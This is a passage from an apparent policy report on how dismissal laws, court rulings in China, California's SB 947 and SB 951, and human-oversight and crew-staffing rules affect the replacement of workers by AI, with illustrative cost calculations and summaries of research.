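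| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway, ages 21–30 | Strong | February 2026 | +2% (not significant) |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway, ages 22–25 | Strong | February 2026 | About −30% in the last month |

Hernæs and Kostøl conclude that institutions alone cannot explain the differences, because the Nordic countries have similar ones. The mix of jobs does not explain the contrast between Sweden and Finland either. When Lodefalk and colleagues gave their Swedish sample Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish team's preferred measure of exposure, the decline barely changed.

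### Job postings in 39 countries

One study directly examined whether dismissal law makes the decline worse. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, and they fell further in countries with stricter employment protection. The university's summary does not give the size of that difference.

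Klein Teeselink and Carey think firms hesitate to hire people who may be hard to dismiss if AI can later do their jobs. The expected cost of firing a new hire can therefore reduce hiring before a firm has bought any AI. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink interpreted separate British research similarly, saying the fall in hiring there "could all just reflect uncertainty" about whether firms will still need people in a few years.

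Countries with strict worker protection rules use less AI, so they should have lost fewer job openings to it. If their job postings nevertheless fell more, a plausible reason is that employers feared having to dismiss new hires later.

Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the fall in hiring. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk and colleagues found that postings for highly exposed jobs then fell by about 12% relative to other jobs, and that any further decline after ChatGPT was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A researcher who only compared postings before and after November 2022 could have attributed much of that fall to AI. Lodefalk and colleagues also report that exposed occupations are no more sensitive to interest rates than others, which leaves the 12% decline partly unexplained. The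 end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring is a possible cause.

Strict protection could make such a slump in hiring worse even without AI. TUAC, though it defends employment protection, accepts that strict rules may reduce hiring when the economic outlook is uncertain. If hiring slumped more in exposed occupations than in others for any reason, job postings in those occupations could fall further in countries with strict rules, even if AI did not influence employers' decisions.

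European data from before generative AI are inconclusive. Albanesi et al. (2024) studied 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that the share of employment in occupations more exposed to AI had grown, especially in those with many young and skilled workers. The size of the increase varied between countries and seemed to depend partly on employment protection, but also on education, competition and how fast technology spread.

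Temporary contracts complicate comparisons based on the law for permanent staff, because a firm that fears future dismissal costs can hire a graduate for a year instead. *Youth employment and temporary contracts in Europe* (2026) finds that young people's temporary work remains a separate segment of the labor market, especially where protection is strict. If employers moved from permanent to temporary hiring, the total number of young employees would not change, even though they had become much easier to replace.

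### A simulation with dismissals blocked

The simulation by Fofanah gives a sense of how many jobs dismissal protection could save if firms can also substitute AI for new hires. Its 25 firms start with eight positions each, and AI systems compete with 300 people for the openings. Each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant and dismisses an employee if

12(w − c) > F

where w is the wage, c the cost of the AI and F the firing cost. With w at 1 and c at 0.7, the firm saves 3.6 over 12 periods. It dismisses the employee if F is 2, the main setting, but not if F is 8, which in effect blocks all dismissals.

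At the main setting, 12.2 fewer people have jobs with AI than in the same market without it. Most workers whom firms dismiss find other jobs. When dismissals are blocked, the gap is still 5.0 people, because AI fills many of the openings. Protection therefore prevents about three-fifths of the job loss.

That share depends heavily on the product market and the price of AI:

| Setting | Jobs lost, dismissals allowed | Jobs lost, dismissals blocked | Share prevented |
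|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs 70% of the wage | 12.2 | 5.0 | 59% |
| Same, but lower prices attract fewer extra customers | 21.6 | 13.0 | 40% |
| AI costs as much as a person | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0% |

Surprisingly, AI displaces the most people in the last row, where it costs the most. Cheap AI leads firms to expand from 250 positions to 312, and people fill some of the new ones. When AI costs as much as a person, firms expand only to 277. They have no reason to dismiss anyone, but AI systems still take many of the openings because they apply constantly and never hold out for higher pay.

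This result depends on treating AI as a job applicant. Fofanah argues that it makes no difference whether a firm hires an AI worker or buys software, because either one fills a position at a certain cost per period. But a manager choosing between a person and equally expensive software would not pick the software because it applied first. Limiting AI systems to one application per period hardly changes the outcome, because they keep other advantages in the application process. Most of those advantages would also disappear if the firm were buying a product.

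Wages in the model are fixed, so workers cannot keep their jobs by accepting less pay, and employers don't have to raise pay when labor is scarce. Fofanah chose stylized parameters to illustrate a mechanism, so the 12.2 and 5.0 figures are not forecasts for any real labor market.

The model's most important omission for dismissal law is that F affects only the decision to dismiss, so firms do not consider when hiring that a person may be expensive to dismiss later. If they did, they would fill more openings with AI, and blocking dismissals would then leave more than 5.0 people without work. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many jobs protection saves, and it cannot test whether strict law reduces hiring.

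### How to isolate the effect of the law

A convincing test would compare employers that face different dismissal rules but have access to the same AI in the same economy. Germany, for example, exempts firms with ten or fewer employees from its dismissal protection law, so researchers could compare firms just below and just above that threshold, before and after ChatGPT's release.

Suppose exempt and covered firms each used to hire 20 young people a year per 100 employees in both exposed and other occupations. After ChatGPT, the exempt firms hire 17 in exposed occupations and 19 in others, while the covered firms hire 15 and 19. Hiring has then fallen by two more in exposed occupations than in others at the exempt firms, and by four more at the covered firms. The law would account for the difference of two hires per 100 employees. Higher interest rates would distort this estimate only if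 they affected exposed jobs differently at firms of slightly different sizes.

Real thresholds are messier because some firms stay small on purpose to avoid the rules, and other obligations may begin at a similar size, as they do in Italy. Results for firms with about ten employees also may not apply well to large companies, where reorganizing is most expensive.

Britain's Employment Rights Act changes unfair-dismissal protection for employers of all sizes at a time when firms are already adopting AI. Researchers could compare Britain with a similar country without such a reform to see whether hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI falls further behind other hiring in Britain. They would need to separate permanent from temporary hires and know which firms use AI. A fall in permanent hiring at firms without AI would point to fear of future dismissal costs, while a fall only at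 firms with AI would suggest that the technology was already doing work that new hires would have done.

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have done this. Klein Teeselink and Carey come closest, but they compared countries rather than following a change in the law. According to its *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, the Brussels research institute CEPS plans to study young workers with European payroll data for 2021 to 2025 and to assess whether European labor institutions soften the effect of AI. The project will compare its results with American ones, so it will also have difficulty separating the effect of dismissal law from that of other differences between Europe and the United States.

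## Laws and court rulings on AI-related dismissals

Most laws on layoffs predate AI. But since 2024, courts in three Chinese cities have ruled against employers that replaced someone with AI, and several American states have adopted rules on AI and layoffs.

Of these rules, only the Chinese rulings directly raise F, the firing cost in a firm's decision to automate, by making it more expensive to replace an employee with AI. Under new notice rules, California, Connecticut and New York ask employers to disclose if AI contributed to a layoff. Another California law governs the use of software to decide whom to dismiss. A California employer can still replace a whole department with AI if it gives the required notice and a person checks any dismissals that software recommends.

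### Two Chinese dismissals

A worker surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, checking the output of large language models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

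An arbitration panel ruled Zhou's dismissal unlawful. The company sued and lost, then lost again on appeal at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on April 28, 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). Zhou was awarded a little over 260,000 yuan, or about 10.4 months' salary, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

The Beijing case concerned a worker surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and closed Liu's department. It dismissed him late that year. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that Liu won in arbitration and in two courts. Beijing's labor bureau published the case in December 2025 as one of its ten "typical" disputes of the year. In 2024 a Guangzhou court reached the same conclusion about a graphic designer, according to China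 Daily.

### Why adopting AI did not end the contract

Both companies relied on Article 40 of China's Labor Contract Law. It lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Guidance for Beijing's courts limits this to changes that neither side could have foreseen when signing the contract. Typical examples are natural disasters and government-ordered relocations.

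The Beijing panel decided that AI did not qualify, because the company had chosen to adopt it and should have expected to update its technology at some point. Dismissing Liu shifted an ordinary business risk onto him. The Hangzhou court reasoned similarly, finding that Zhou's company was not downsizing or in difficulty and that his contract had not become impossible to perform (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*).

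The argument from foresight is weak in Liu's case because few people in 2009 expected AI to map roads. The argument from choice is better, but it does not clearly establish what counts as a major change, because the Hangzhou court's examples include mergers, which companies also choose.

Both employers also handled the dismissals badly. Liu's employer could not show that it had tried to negotiate a new contract with him, and the Hangzhou court considered a 40% pay cut unreasonable. Neither case shows what would happen if an employer offered retraining and a similar job at similar pay, and the employee refused.

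Employers can still lawfully retrain or transfer the worker, or negotiate a departure. According to CGTN (2026), the Hangzhou court encouraged firms to train people for more skilled work first, and to cover costs such as a longer commute if they transfer someone. Article 41 of the same law also permits redundancies after "major technological innovation" if the employer follows the required procedure. It covers cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, so a company may find it easier to justify replacing 30 people with AI than one.

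The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026) claims that no Western country has made such dismissals illegal. That is broadly right about the grounds for dismissal, but most OECD countries set conditions, such as first trying to move the worker to another post, so the practical difference from China is smaller than the headline suggests. The contrast is clearer in Australia, where employers can generally dismiss people whose jobs new technology has made unnecessary if they consult unions and make redundancy payments, as the labor lawyer Joellen Riley told Information Age.

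### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Both workers received money, so in practice the rulings put a price on replacement and do not prevent it.

It is unclear how much Zhou's employer paid him in total. Information Age describes the 260,000 yuan as "further compensation." If it came on top of the company's offer, Zhou received about 23 months' salary. If it was the whole amount, he got less than the company had offered him.

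Suppose AI could do Zhou's job for 60,000 yuan a year. The company would save 240,000 yuan a year and recover the dismissal cost in about 13 months at the lower figure, or 29 months at the higher one. If it planned over three years, it would still replace him unless the system was expensive to install.

Long-serving staff cost more to dismiss. Chinese severance is normally one month's pay per year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. (Zhou's award was larger than this formula implies, perhaps because it also covered what Sixth Tone calls "related losses.") After 15 years, someone like Liu would be owed about 15 months' pay for a lawful dismissal and 30 for an unlawful one. For someone hired a year ago, the difference is only one month's pay. The rulings therefore do little for recent graduates, even those who find jobs.

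An employer also has to consider how likely the worker is to sue. If one in four people in Liu's position sued and won, the extra 15 months would cost an average of less than four months per dismissal. But workers may be becoming more likely to sue. Hangzhou handled 12,359 labor disputes in 2025, 62% more than the year before, though most probably had nothing to do with AI.

### Whether other Chinese courts must follow

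China's published model cases, known as typical cases, show judges which outcomes the authorities favor but do not formally bind other courts. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, therefore goes too far in comparing them to binding precedent in the United States. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* describes typical cases as a way for the top court's president to convey judicial policy, because formal interpretations take longer to write.

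The Hangzhou and Beijing cases carry less authority than a case from the Supreme People's Court because a city court and a city labor bureau published them. The definition of "objective circumstances" in Liu's case comes from guidance that applies only in Beijing. A judge in another province could read the national law differently, though cases in three cities have now had the same result.

China's government wants AI adoption across key sectors to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it also fears unrest over lost jobs. Scanlon reports that after taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the authorities froze approvals for the company's new vehicles for several months. Such a freeze can slow the replacement of workers more than severance pay does, because it also affects companies that have no drivers to dismiss.

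### Human review of dismissals in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," on September 30, 2026. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted to stop workplace software from getting people fired by mistake (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*).

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If that person cannot corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

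Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. An earlier version also let workers sue for damages, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law does not define "primarily," so employers may argue that software played only a supporting role. But in an enforcement case, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

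SB 947 does not restrict the decision to replace people with AI. Suppose an insurer decides to replace 60 of its 200 claims handlers. If it uses software to rank the handlers and dismisses the bottom 60, someone has to check those results. At three hours per person and $60 an hour, the checks would cost $10,800, or $180 per dismissal. Coatanlem and Coste estimate that large American restructuring plans cost seven months' salary per person, which would be $35,000 at a salary of $60,000. The review is unlikely to change how many people lose their jobs, though it might change which people do.

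### Layoff notices that mention AI

The governor signed SB 951 on the same day. California already required 60 days' notice when a workplace with at least 75 employees closes, moves far away, or lays off 50 or more people within 30 days. Under the new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must also disclose in the notice whether the layoff was caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other technology replacing or automating jobs. If so, they must give the number of jobs, their occupations and locations, the tasks to be automated, and the type of technology. The state will publish quarterly summaries of these notices.

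The statute sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds no new penalty. Employers that fail to give the required notice already face up to $500 a day, but it is uncertain whether that penalty would apply to a notice that left out AI. An employer that lays off 45 people in January and 45 in March does not have to give notice under this law.

Earlier drafts went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), one required 90 days' notice for cuts affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and let displaced workers at larger employers bid first for other jobs there. Several drafts also required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law only directs a state agency to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, so it does not regulate hiring, where the American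 payroll data show most of the change so far.

New York's labor department added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

### No reports in New York

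In the year after New York made that change, no employer cited AI in a notice. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of all the cuts it counted and 2.6 times the number for the same period in 2025.

If just 5% of those cuts were in New York, the state would have lost about 7,100 jobs to AI. Some of the layoffs would have been too small to require a notice, and the two counts cover slightly different months, but a total of zero is still not believable. Challenger's figure may also be wrong, because it relies on the reasons employers choose to give.

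A company looks more efficient and less careless to investors if it attributes job cuts to AI than if it admits it hired too many people. Tolomia (2026), in *China is trying to stop AI from becoming a layoff machine*, calls this "AI-washing." Mentioning AI on a government form brings no such benefit and may attract bad publicity, anger staff or prompt questions from regulators. The same company could therefore exaggerate AI's role in an earnings call and leave it out of its layoff notice. In China, blaming AI for a dismissal can also help the worker win in court.

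Even an honest employer may not know what to report. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Suppose a retailer has 200 support agents, sales fall by 15%, and AI lets each agent handle 15% more inquiries. The retailer now needs 148 agents and lays off 52. Without AI it would have laid off 30, so AI accounts for 22 of the 52 cuts. Whether that counts as a "substantial part" is a matter of opinion.

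California's form requires more detail, which makes a false answer riskier but also gives employers more reason to avoid the subject. The state could check the notices against what the same companies tell investors. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor. One sponsor of the House version says it would also produce data on hiring. That would fill the largest gap in the state laws, though AI's effect would be even harder to determine for jobs that were never created.

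### How employers are likely to respond

No study has yet measured the effect of any of these rules. The predictions below are based on what each rule costs an employer and what it does not cover.

| Rule | Effect on the cost of replacing staff | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rulings | Higher, especially for long-serving staff | Negotiated departures, attrition, or dismissals that cite another reason |
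| Layoff notices in California, Connecticut and New York | Almost none | Leaving out AI, or keeping layoffs below the threshold |
| California's SB 947 | A few hours of review per dismissal | A brief check by a manager, or less reliance on software |

In China, Zhou's employer relabeled an AI-related dismissal as the result of restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and Zhou learned about the role of AI only during arbitration. That explanation did not help the company, but other employers may choose a better one. Because the Hangzhou court contrasted AI with downsizing and business difficulties, a company could install AI, wait for a bad year and then dismiss people for economic reasons. More dismissals would then happen in recessions, when new jobs are hardest to find.

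Attrition is simpler than dismissal because none of these rules stops an employer from leaving a post empty. Where turnover is high, a firm could shrink its staff this way almost as quickly as through layoffs. Attrition would take much longer in a map-making department where people stay for 15 years, so the Chinese rulings should delay the replacement of workers by AI most in workplaces like that.

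Outsourcing could weaken the Chinese rulings further. If Zhou's employer had hired a contractor to do his checking work, it could have canceled the contract once AI could do the work well enough. The contractor would then have lost business and might have had lawful grounds to dismiss its staff. An employer that expects to automate a job soon has a reason to use a contractor from the start.

New firms have the largest advantage because they can design their work around AI and never hire the people it would replace. If a new firm takes customers from an established competitor, the competitor may have to cut jobs anyway, for reasons a Chinese court is more likely to accept. The protection will probably last longest where customers rarely switch, and it may not last long in online services.

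### When delay helps workers

If rules on dismissal mostly postpone job losses, their value depends on what workers gain from the extra time. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually automates 35% of work, whatever the speed of adoption. Displaced workers need retraining or similar help before they can start a new job, and the number of places is limited. The number who complete this step each year is

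M = Z(1 − exp(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people waiting or retraining, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue.

In the main scenario, ρ is 1.26 a year and Z is about 26 people per 1,000 workers. With no queue, a person needs about nine and a half months on average. The average rises to a year if 10 people per 1,000 are in the system, and to almost four years if 100 are, when some people give up and leave the labor force.

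Levy Yeyati compares two transitions, one in which AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use and one in which it takes 4.4 years. Both displace about 315 people per 1,000 workers. About 25 of them (8%) leave the labor force for good in the slow transition, compared with about 82 (26%) in the fast one.

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, so slower adoption is not always better. The table shows how large the remaining gain in labor productivity must be for the benefits of the fast transition to equal its harms. The calculation includes some value for the free time of people who stop working.

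| People the system can handle per year, as a share of the workforce | Productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption |
|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% |
| 2.63% (main scenario) | 7.2% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% |

Levy Yeyati uses OECD research to set the productivity gain at about 4% in a low case and about 9% in a high case. In the main scenario, the slow transition is better in the low case and the fast one is better in the high case. Delay is worth less when places are plentiful, because the queue stays short, and somewhat less when they are extremely scarce, because many people give up even in the slow transition.

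The model compares different speeds of AI adoption, not different start dates. If a firing cost held back every firm for three years and they then all automated at once, the queue would form later but be just as long. That could happen if firms face similar firing costs and AI becomes cheap enough for all of them at about the same time. China's severance formula might spread dismissals out more, because employees with short service are cheaper to dismiss and would tend to go first.

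Employers have little reason to consider the queue. At the peak of the slow transition, each additional displaced worker costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, by making them wait longer or give up. Five years later the cost is 0.46 years, partly because the model discounts later losses. The difference is about ten months' earnings, close to Zhou's award. An employer that already paid for the dismissed worker's own losses would need to face an extra charge of roughly that size to account for the effect on others. Severance is a crude substitute because it costs the same whether the queue is long or short, and it does not fund more training places.

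These estimates are weak mainly because nobody has measured how many displaced workers a real economy can absorb each year. They also depend heavily on how much work AI eventually automates. If the share is 25% instead of 35%, the gain needed to justify fast adoption in the main scenario falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. The model also leaves out young people who never get a first job. If firms shrink by not hiring, fewer experienced workers have to look for new jobs, but the delay may harm people who were about to start their careers.

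Governments could use the extra time to add training places. In the model, expanding capacity by 5% a year reduces the gain needed from 7.2% to 6.5%. Accurate layoff notices would help governments decide which courses to expand, but California requires only 60 days' notice, and retraining takes nine and a half months even without a queue.

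## Rules that require a person in AI-run work

A new firm can avoid every dismissal rule by never hiring the people whom AI would replace, but it cannot avoid a rule that requires a person to take part in the work. Such a rule raises the cost of running AI in existing jobs, new posts and new firms. Unlike a firing cost, it does not make employers wary of hiring.

Some of these rules are staffing mandates, such as a minimum crew for every train. Others are human oversight requirements, under which a firm must have someone who can check and correct an AI system. Oversight requirements rarely limit how much work one person may check, though that amount largely determines their effect on jobs.

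### Jobs, accountability and influence

People defend these rules as a way to keep jobs, keep someone accountable for errors, and preserve people's influence over institutions. A rule can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. If a bank replaces 50 loan officers with AI and one manager who signs every decision, customers know whom to blame for a wrongful refusal, but 49 jobs are gone. If the manager has no time to read the applications, even the accountability is mostly formal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

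The argument about influence is newer. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any sudden takeover or hostile AI. Companies and governments have so far needed people's labour, which gives those people some power. Employees can resign, strike or refuse an order, and a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them prosperous. An institution that replaces people with AI has less reason to consider their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

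Employees' influence over what an organization does depends on how many people can stop the work and whether they can do so without losing their jobs. Requiring a human reviewer does not automatically preserve that influence. Suppose a government wants its tax office to harass critics. If the office has 1,000 inspectors, many of them would have to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. If it uses AI and 20 reviewers, the government needs only 20 compliant people, and the office still obeys a law that requires human review.

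The disempowerment argument is a forecast with disputed assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of disempowerment scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human control. Political resistance, which already includes staffing mandates, could interrupt that progress.

### How many systems one reviewer covers

Suppose an AI system that replaces one employee costs €20,000 a year, the employee costs €50,000, and the law requires a human reviewer who costs €60,000. If one reviewer covers five systems, the reviewer adds €12,000 to the cost of each, and the firm still saves €18,000 per job. If the law limits each reviewer to two systems, the reviewer adds €30,000 to the cost of each, and the firm saves nothing.

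With n systems per reviewer, and ignoring installation and firing costs, substitution pays if

20,000 + 60,000/n < 50,000

which is true whenever n is greater than 2. The table adds the time a reviewer has for each decision, assuming that each system makes 200 decisions a day and the reviewer works eight hours.

| Systems per reviewer | Yearly cost of AI per job | Saving per job | Reviewers per 100 jobs replaced | Time per decision |
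|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €80,000 | −€30,000 | 100 | 144 seconds |
| 2 | €50,000 | 0 | 50 | 72 seconds |
| 5 | €32,000 | €18,000 | 20 | 29 seconds |
| 10 | €26,000 | €24,000 | 10 | 14 seconds |
| 40 | €21,500 | €28,500 | 2.5 | 4 seconds |

A strict ratio of human reviewers to AI systems saves jobs mainly by making AI unprofitable. The reviewer jobs replace only some of the jobs lost. If each system replaces one employee and the rule requires one reviewer per five systems, a firm that replaces 100 employees needs 20 reviewers, who may not come from the original 100.

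A firm that has replaced 100 jobs gains €600,000 a year if it can raise the limit from five systems per reviewer to ten. It could lobby the regulator, count everyone on the payroll instead of only those on duty, or redefine a "system." A train or a truck is easy to count as one system, but one AI program can do the work of ten claims handlers or ten thousand, so a limit of five systems per reviewer means little for office work unless the law counts decisions or hours instead.

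Cheaper AI also makes most ratios less effective at preventing substitution. If AI costs €5,000 per job, a firm with one reviewer for every two systems saves €15,000 per job. Only the strictest ratio in the table would still prevent substitution if AI were free, because the reviewer alone costs more than the employee.

### What existing rules require

| Rule | Who must take part | Powers | How much one person may cover | Status in December 2026 |
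|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Trained staff chosen by the firm using the system | Disregard, override or stop the system | No general limit | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US train-crew rule | Usually an engineer and a conductor | Run and secure the train | Two people per train, with exceptions | In force; a court upheld it in August 2026 |
| California's AB 316 and AB 2286 | A safety operator in each heavy driverless truck | Take over the driving | One truck | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
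| China's guidelines for fully driverless taxis | A remote safety officer | Take control in an emergency | Three cars | Trial guidelines from 2023 |
| EU rule on financial services sold online | A person, if the customer asks for one | Not specified | No limit | Applies since June 2026 |

Only the American and Chinese transport rules set ratios. The two European rules cover services where the firm decides how many people it needs.

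### Human oversight in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide whom to hire or dismiss. So a company can replace its advertising copywriters with AI without appointing anyone to review its output.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reject their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which a firm uses it. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves firms free to organize their own resources. A firm could therefore have one person oversee five systems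 or 500, as long as it can argue that the oversight is adequate.

In one case, the Act does specify how many people must check a system's output. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Firms do not yet have to follow the oversight rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before most would have taken effect in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). One reason for the delay was that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply.

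The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still allows national rules and collective agreements that protect workers' rights more strongly than it does when employers use AI. A government could argue that this lets it require a minimum number of reviewers, and a union could bargain for one, as the East Coast dockworkers bargained over cranes.

### The right to reach a person

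Since June 2026, EU consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool when buying a financial service online have had the right to ask for a person. Spain went further with a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies and utilities insist on speaking to a person and sets targets for how quickly companies answer calls. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

A customer's right to speak to a person keeps fewer jobs than a fixed staffing ratio would. If a call center needs 100 agents and AI can take the calls, but 15% of callers ask for a person, the company needs about 15 agents. It could cut that to five by improving its AI until only 5% of callers ask, or by making those who ask wait so long that most give up. A limit on waiting time, such as Spain's, makes the second method harder. Reaching an agent doesn't help a customer whose problem the agent has no authority to fix.

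### Two people on every train

American railroads shrank their crews from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, and some have since moved to one. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, the national safety regulator, set a general minimum of two. Eight railroads and trade groups sued. In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected their case by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

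The engineer drives the train, while the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Small and mid-size railroads can still use one person after notifying the FRA and adopting some safety rules, provided the train carries no hazardous materials or the operation had already run for two years. The largest railroads, and others that want to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need approval. To get it, they must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

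It is plausible that a second crew member prevents accidents, but the evidence is limited. Regulators took up the issue after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. The FRA also cited research on the mental demands of the job and testimony from crews. A former engineer described a conductor who climbed onto the front of the engine to warn a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed.

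The FRA's statistics are less convincing. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two people aboard, so most of that rise probably happened under the staffing that the rule preserves. In 2019 the FRA concluded that its data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* still makes that argument. The court held, without deciding who was right about safety, that an agency may act on research, testimony and reasonable predictions before there have been enough crashes to settle the question.

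Little is known about the rule's effect on employment. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million in total over ten years. Even if all of that were wages, it would pay for fewer than ten conductors at $100,000 a year each. Either the rule saves almost no jobs, or it costs much more than the FRA estimated. The railroads say that lost labor savings are the largest cost, but the court found that they had not supported this with evidence about the final rule. A good estimate would depend on how many railroads would switch to one-person crews and how many could get approval, and the rule is too new for either to be known.

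The rule's history has been unstable. The FRA proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, then dropped it in 2019 and also tried to block state crew laws. It lost in court in 2021 and later made a new proposal, which about 98.5% of the 13,500 public comments supported. The Trump administration defended the rule even though a Democratic administration had issued it, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, thanked the administration. A future administration could still repeal the rule or make exceptions easier to get.

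Railroads also compete with trucks, and automation could give trucking a labor-cost advantage, according to a study the railroads' trade association submitted in 2022. If trains need two people and trucks need none, some freight will move to the road, and a rule meant to keep railroad jobs could reduce them.

### Drivers for driverless trucks

California has twice come close to requiring a person in heavy driverless trucks. AB 316, a bill sponsored by the Teamsters union, would have required safety drivers in these trucks for at least five years. The governor vetoed it, saying that existing regulation was enough, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The next year he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286. According to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*, that bill would also have required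 the Department of Motor Vehicles to recommend whether to keep, change or drop the requirement once it had data on crashes.

Requiring one person per truck removes almost all the labor saving. Suppose a driver costs $90,000 a year and an automated driving system costs $40,000. With a safety operator on board who costs as much as the driver, the trucking company pays $130,000 and would need $40,000 in other benefits, such as fewer crashes, to break even. If one remote worker paid $100,000 could look after ten trucks, the total would be $50,000 per truck.

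The state has instead chosen a permit system. The DMV's rules of April 28, 2026 allow companies with permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles of more than 10,001 pounds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). An earlier draft, which the governor cited in vetoing AB 2286, moved companies toward driverless operation in phases, with minimum test mileage and a ban on hazardous cargo, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286* (2024). Under such a system, a company can remove the person sooner if its trucks perform well, whereas AB 316 would have kept a driver for five years regardless of performance.

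Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get permission to test autonomous trucks in California (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). The Teamsters have sued the state's DMV over its driverless truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). A California bill, AB 33, would bar autonomous vehicles from making deliveries to homes and businesses without a human operator on board. Lawmakers carried it over from 2025 (California Air Resources Board, *Assembly Bill 33*, 2025). The bill's author says it "protects public safety and supports California's workforce," as quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis.

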